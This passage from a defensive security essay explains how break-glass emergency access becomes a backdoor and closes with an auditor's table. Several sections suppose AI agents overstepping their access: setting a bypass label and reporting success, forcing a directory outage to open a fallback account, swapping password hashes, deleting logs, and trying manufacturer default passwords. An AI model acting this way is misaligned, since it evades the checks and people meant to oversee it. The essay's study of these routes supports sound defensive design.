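The emergency accounts' exemption from sign-in policies becomes a backdoor when other accounts receive it too. For example, an executive's phone breaks at an airport, and an administrator adds her to the exempt group so she can read her email. If this happens once a month and the administrator forgets to undo one case in four, the group has nine extra members after three years. The company's sign-in rules no longer apply to those nine accounts, some of which may belong to programs.

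The emergency group should have a fixed number of members, so any other number is a fault and is easy to detect. The company should keep temporary exceptions in a separate group, where each has an end date and an owner. It should also send an alarm whenever the emergency group changes.

Powerful accounts can also lack protection without any formal exemption. In August 2025 Microsoft described how a criminal group it calls Storm-0501 attacked a large company with several subsidiaries. The intruders already controlled parts of the company's own network and wanted to get into its cloud systems. They tried to sign in as several privileged users and failed, probably because of sign-in policies and multi-factor authentication.

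Then they found an account that belonged to no person and had the Global Administrator role in Entra ID. A synchronisation program copied the account's password from the company's own directory to the cloud, so the intruders reset the password in the directory, waited for the copy and signed in. Entra ID required a second factor but, because the account had none registered, prompted them to register their own. They still needed a computer that the sign-in policy accepted, and they found one on the network. With full control, they copied the company's data, deleted much of it along with backups, and demanded a ransom.

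Microsoft does not say that this was an emergency account, but an old emergency account could easily look the same. It would have the highest role, no regular user and perhaps no second factor because somebody wanted it to be simple to use. Registering two security keys to the account would have blocked the easiest way in. Creating it only in Entra ID, as Microsoft recommends for emergency accounts, would also have prevented the password reset.

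An agent that handles password resets in a company's own directory could follow the same route. The designer should therefore draw an edge in the reach graph from that directory to every cloud account whose password it supplies. If an account has no second factor, the designer should also draw an edge to it from anyone who knows its password.

Permissions build up as exemptions do. Bistolfi and colleagues say this happens because permissions are easier to grant than to remove. In the Microsoft intrusion they discuss, the old test account had access to an application with high permissions. The attacker used that application to create others and eventually read corporate mailboxes. A review of the account alone might have missed the risk, because the dangerous permissions belonged to the application.

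### A flag that anyone can set

Instead of an emergency account, some systems let people bypass a check by adding a label to an ordinary request. Binary Authorization, a Google Cloud service, checks programs before they run on a Kubernetes cluster and can refuse any that lack an approved signature. If the checking process breaks during an outage, a developer can add a one-line break-glass label to the program's description, and the cluster runs it anyway. Google Cloud records the override in its audit log.

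The label requires no special permission, so anyone who can deploy a program can use it, including an agent, which wouldn't need to find a stolen token. The agent may just read in the documentation that the label makes an error go away, add it to the file, and report that the deployment now works. Once the line is in a template, every later deployment made from that template skips the signature check.

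Asking for a reason does little to prevent this. Cloud Run, another Google service, requires a written justification for its version of the override, but a language model can write a plausible one in a second. Such a justification is less informative than the meaningless text that hospital staff typed in Buenos Aires.

The fix is to limit who may set the label. Kubernetes lets administrators reject requests based on their content and sender, so they can add a rule that refuses the label from everyone except the emergency users. However, people rarely create running programs directly. They submit a description, and a built-in controller creates the programs from it under its own identity. A rule that checks only this last step can identify the controller but not the person or agent behind it. The rule must therefore also cover every type of description the controller uses. The agent must also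 be unable to edit the rule.

Searching the code repositories for the break-glass credential's label shows how far it has spread. Outside an emergency, the label should not appear in any file. The audit log shows uses that left no trace in a file, and each should match an emergency that people remember.

### Fallbacks that open during an outage

A local account that works only while the directory is down seems safer than one that always works. Apache SkyWalking, an open-source tool for monitoring applications, offers such an account in its web interface, Horizon. Apache SkyWalking's *Break-Glass Access* gives the exact rule. Horizon accepts the emergency name and password only if two conditions hold:

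- Administrators have set Horizon to check sign-ins against an LDAP directory, a common type of company directory.
- Horizon's most recent test of that directory has failed, because it could not connect, sign in or search.

Once a test succeeds, Horizon rejects the emergency account even with the right password. The rule therefore stops a thief who has the password but has to wait for an outage, though not one who can cause an outage.

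Many identities can break the connection to the directory. An agent that manages the network can block it with a firewall rule, which is also how SkyWalking suggests testing emergency access. An agent that rotates passwords can change the one Horizon uses to sign in to the directory. Overloading the directory might also work, since one failed connection test is enough. The outage can last less than a minute and still give someone lasting access, because a session opened during it has the administrator role by default and stays valid until it expires or the user logs out.

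The agent would also need the password. Horizon stores only a hash of it, in a form that makes guessing slow, so a long random password should withstand guessing. But an agent that can edit Horizon's configuration can replace the hash with the hash of a password it chose. If it also manages the firewall, it has everything it needs to sign in. Horizon's only record of the sign-in is a warning in the application log, which an agent that runs the server could delete.

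The rule also doesn't cover some emergencies. If an agent removes every administrator from the directory but leaves it running, or if someone misconfigures the roles, Horizon's test succeeds and the emergency account stays closed. This type of fallback is therefore useful for little besides a directory outage, and people need another way in for a lockout.

In the reach graph, the outage and the password are two items needed together, so any agent that can obtain both can reach the account. To fix this, the company keeps Horizon's configuration away from any agent that can interrupt the directory, sends the log directly to the log account, and ends all emergency sessions when the directory recovers. SkyWalking also suggests a lesser role than administrator where people do not need to manage users during an outage. An auditor should be suspicious of any emergency sign-in that follows a very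 short directory failure.

### Accounts built into products

A company can also acquire a backdoor in a product it buys. Manufacturers sometimes leave an account in a product so that their own staff can develop or repair the product. If every copy has the same password, anyone who learns it from one copy can use it on all the others.

On 2 July 2025 Cisco published a security advisory about Unified Communications Manager, which runs companies' telephone systems. A limited set of versions distributed through Cisco's support centre contained an account, intended for use during development, that had complete control of the system and a fixed password. Customers could not change the password or delete the account, and an attacker who knew the password could sign in over the network. Cisco rated the flaw 10, the highest severity, and offered a software update as the only remedy. It had found the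 account in its own tests and knew of no attacks.

The alarm calls for emergency access may depend on a telephone system. Someone with complete control of that system could stop the calls from reaching anybody.

Manufacturers print some built-in passwords in manuals, so a language model may have learned them from its training data. An agent using that model could then try one when a normal sign-in fails, much as a technician would, without having to search for it.

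Before buying a product, the company should ask the manufacturer for a written list of every built-in account and how to disable it. It should also allow access to the product's administration page only from the clean workstation, which limits the damage from accounts the manufacturer forgot to list. After an advisory about such an account, engineers install the update and then search the logs for earlier sign-ins to it, since it may have been open for months.

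### Access kept for an outsider

Many suppliers keep a way into their customers' systems for support, and governments have repeatedly asked technology companies to keep one for the police. In both cases someone outside the customer's organisation holds the credential, so the customer can't put it in a safe, choose who holds it or replace it if it's stolen.

The best-known argument against such access is *Keys Under Doormats* (2015), by Harold Abelson, Ross Anderson and 13 other computer scientists and security specialists. American and British officials wanted a way to read encrypted messages and data, and the paper gives three main objections. Providers would have to give up good practices such as deleting message keys after use, which keeps old messages safe if someone later steals a key. The added complexity of the access system would create new flaws. Whoever kept the keys would become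 a target for capable attackers, because one theft would expose many people.

A later intrusion gives some support to the third objection. In November 2024 the FBI and CISA, the American cyber security agency, said that hackers linked to the Chinese government had broken into several telecommunications companies and copied, among other things, information that police had requested under court orders. In their statement, the agencies did not say that the hackers got in through the police access itself.

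The strongest reply accepts the danger of a central key and tries to limit it through design. In 2018 Stefan Savage, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, proposed a method for opening locked phones that works only for someone who has physical possession of the phone for a set period. An attacker could not use it remotely or on millions of phones at once. Ray Ozzie, formerly Microsoft's chief software architect, argued the same year that phone makers could probably protect one more key, because they already guard keys that a thief could use to install hostile software on every phone.

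Critics answered that a company signs software only occasionally, whereas police requests would arrive constantly from many places, so more people would handle the access key and could make mistakes. This seems right, and it resembles the problem with emergency accounts that people use every day. But Savage's proposal still weakens the claim that all such access must endanger everybody.

His reply helps less with suppliers' support access, which is usually remote. A supplier that signs in to hundreds of customers' systems with the same credential has created the danger that *Keys Under Doormats* warns about. Customers can reduce that danger by disabling the supplier's account between support cases and enabling it for a few hours when they need help. Some suppliers build in a similar step. Microsoft's Customer Lockbox asks the customer to approve a request before a Microsoft engineer can see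 the customer's data, except in emergencies such as major outages.

The warning sign is a supplier sign-in that matches no open support case. To find one, the company needs to record the supplier's sign-ins in its own log account. If the supplier's support staff use an agent, the company should ask the supplier which of the company's systems the agent can reach, because the company's reach graph will not include that agent.

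### Emergency powers for the agent itself

The vendors who use "break-glass" for an agent's temporary extra powers have a serious argument. In the timeline for the 200-person company, people first act 47 minutes after the alarm. If the cause is a full disk or a bad update, an agent with enough permissions might fix it before customers notice and without waking the engineer.

Giving the agent the emergency credential would defeat most of the credential's purpose. The agent may have caused the emergency, in which case the extra powers go to the program that people most need to stop. An attacker who can write to the error logs could convince the agent that there is an emergency. If high error rates activate the powers automatically, an agent that causes errors also gives itself more access, just as an agent that blocks a directory can open SkyWalking's fallback.

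Suppose, as a rough estimate, that the agent saves 45 minutes each time it acts correctly and loses three days each time it acts wrongly with full power, as the disk-wiping error did at Google. Three days are 96 times as long as 45 minutes, so the company loses time overall if more than about one action in 97 goes wrong. To be 95% confident that the error rate is lower than that, the company would need to see about 290 correct actions in a row, which would take 24 years at one night-time incident a month. Tests in a copy of the system could supply cases faster, but unusual emergencies are the cases they are least likely to include.

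The company can get much of the speed without the risk by giving a small program, outside the agent's reach, a list of specific repairs that are easy to undo, such as reverting the latest update or adding up to ten servers. The agent can request any of these repairs at night, and the program limits how often. For anything else, the on-call engineer has to approve each specific action on a phone. These approval requests need a limit too, because an engineer who keeps getting them at three in the morning may approve one just to make them stop, as Uber's contractor did.

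None of this uses the break-glass credential. If the agent keeps requesting the same repair and people keep approving it, they can add it to the list after a review during working hours. A request for broad or open-ended power should alert someone immediately, even at night.

### A table for the auditor

An auditor should work from settings and logs, because the people who run an emergency path often describe it as it was when they set it up. The auditor needs read-only access to the log account and the systems themselves, because the accounts that the agent manages are a poor source of settings or logs.

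| Where the backdoor forms | What to examine | Warning sign | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine use | Every use in the past year, with its reason and review | The same task twice, or a use that nobody reviewed | Build a normal tool for the task |
| Exempt group | Its members, and who can change them | Anyone other than the emergency accounts | Remove them; give temporary exceptions their own group and an end date |
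| Powerful accounts | Their sign-in methods, and where their passwords come from | No second factor, or a password that another directory supplies | Register security keys; create the account only in the system it opens |
| Bypass flag | Who can set it, and every file and log entry that contains it | The agent or its pipeline can set it | Allow it only for emergency users |
| Triggered fallback | What counts as an outage, and who can cause one | One identity can cause the outage and learn or replace the password | Separate the two powers; end sessions when the directory recovers |
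| Built-in account | The manufacturer's list, and a test of each account | A password that the customer cannot change | Update or replace the product; restrict its network access |
| Outsider's access | The supplier's sign-ins and the support cases | A sign-in without a case, or an account that is always active | Disable the account between cases |
| Agent's emergency powers | What the agent gains, and what activates it | The agent can activate the powers by itself | Offer a short list of reversible repairs; have a person approve the rest |
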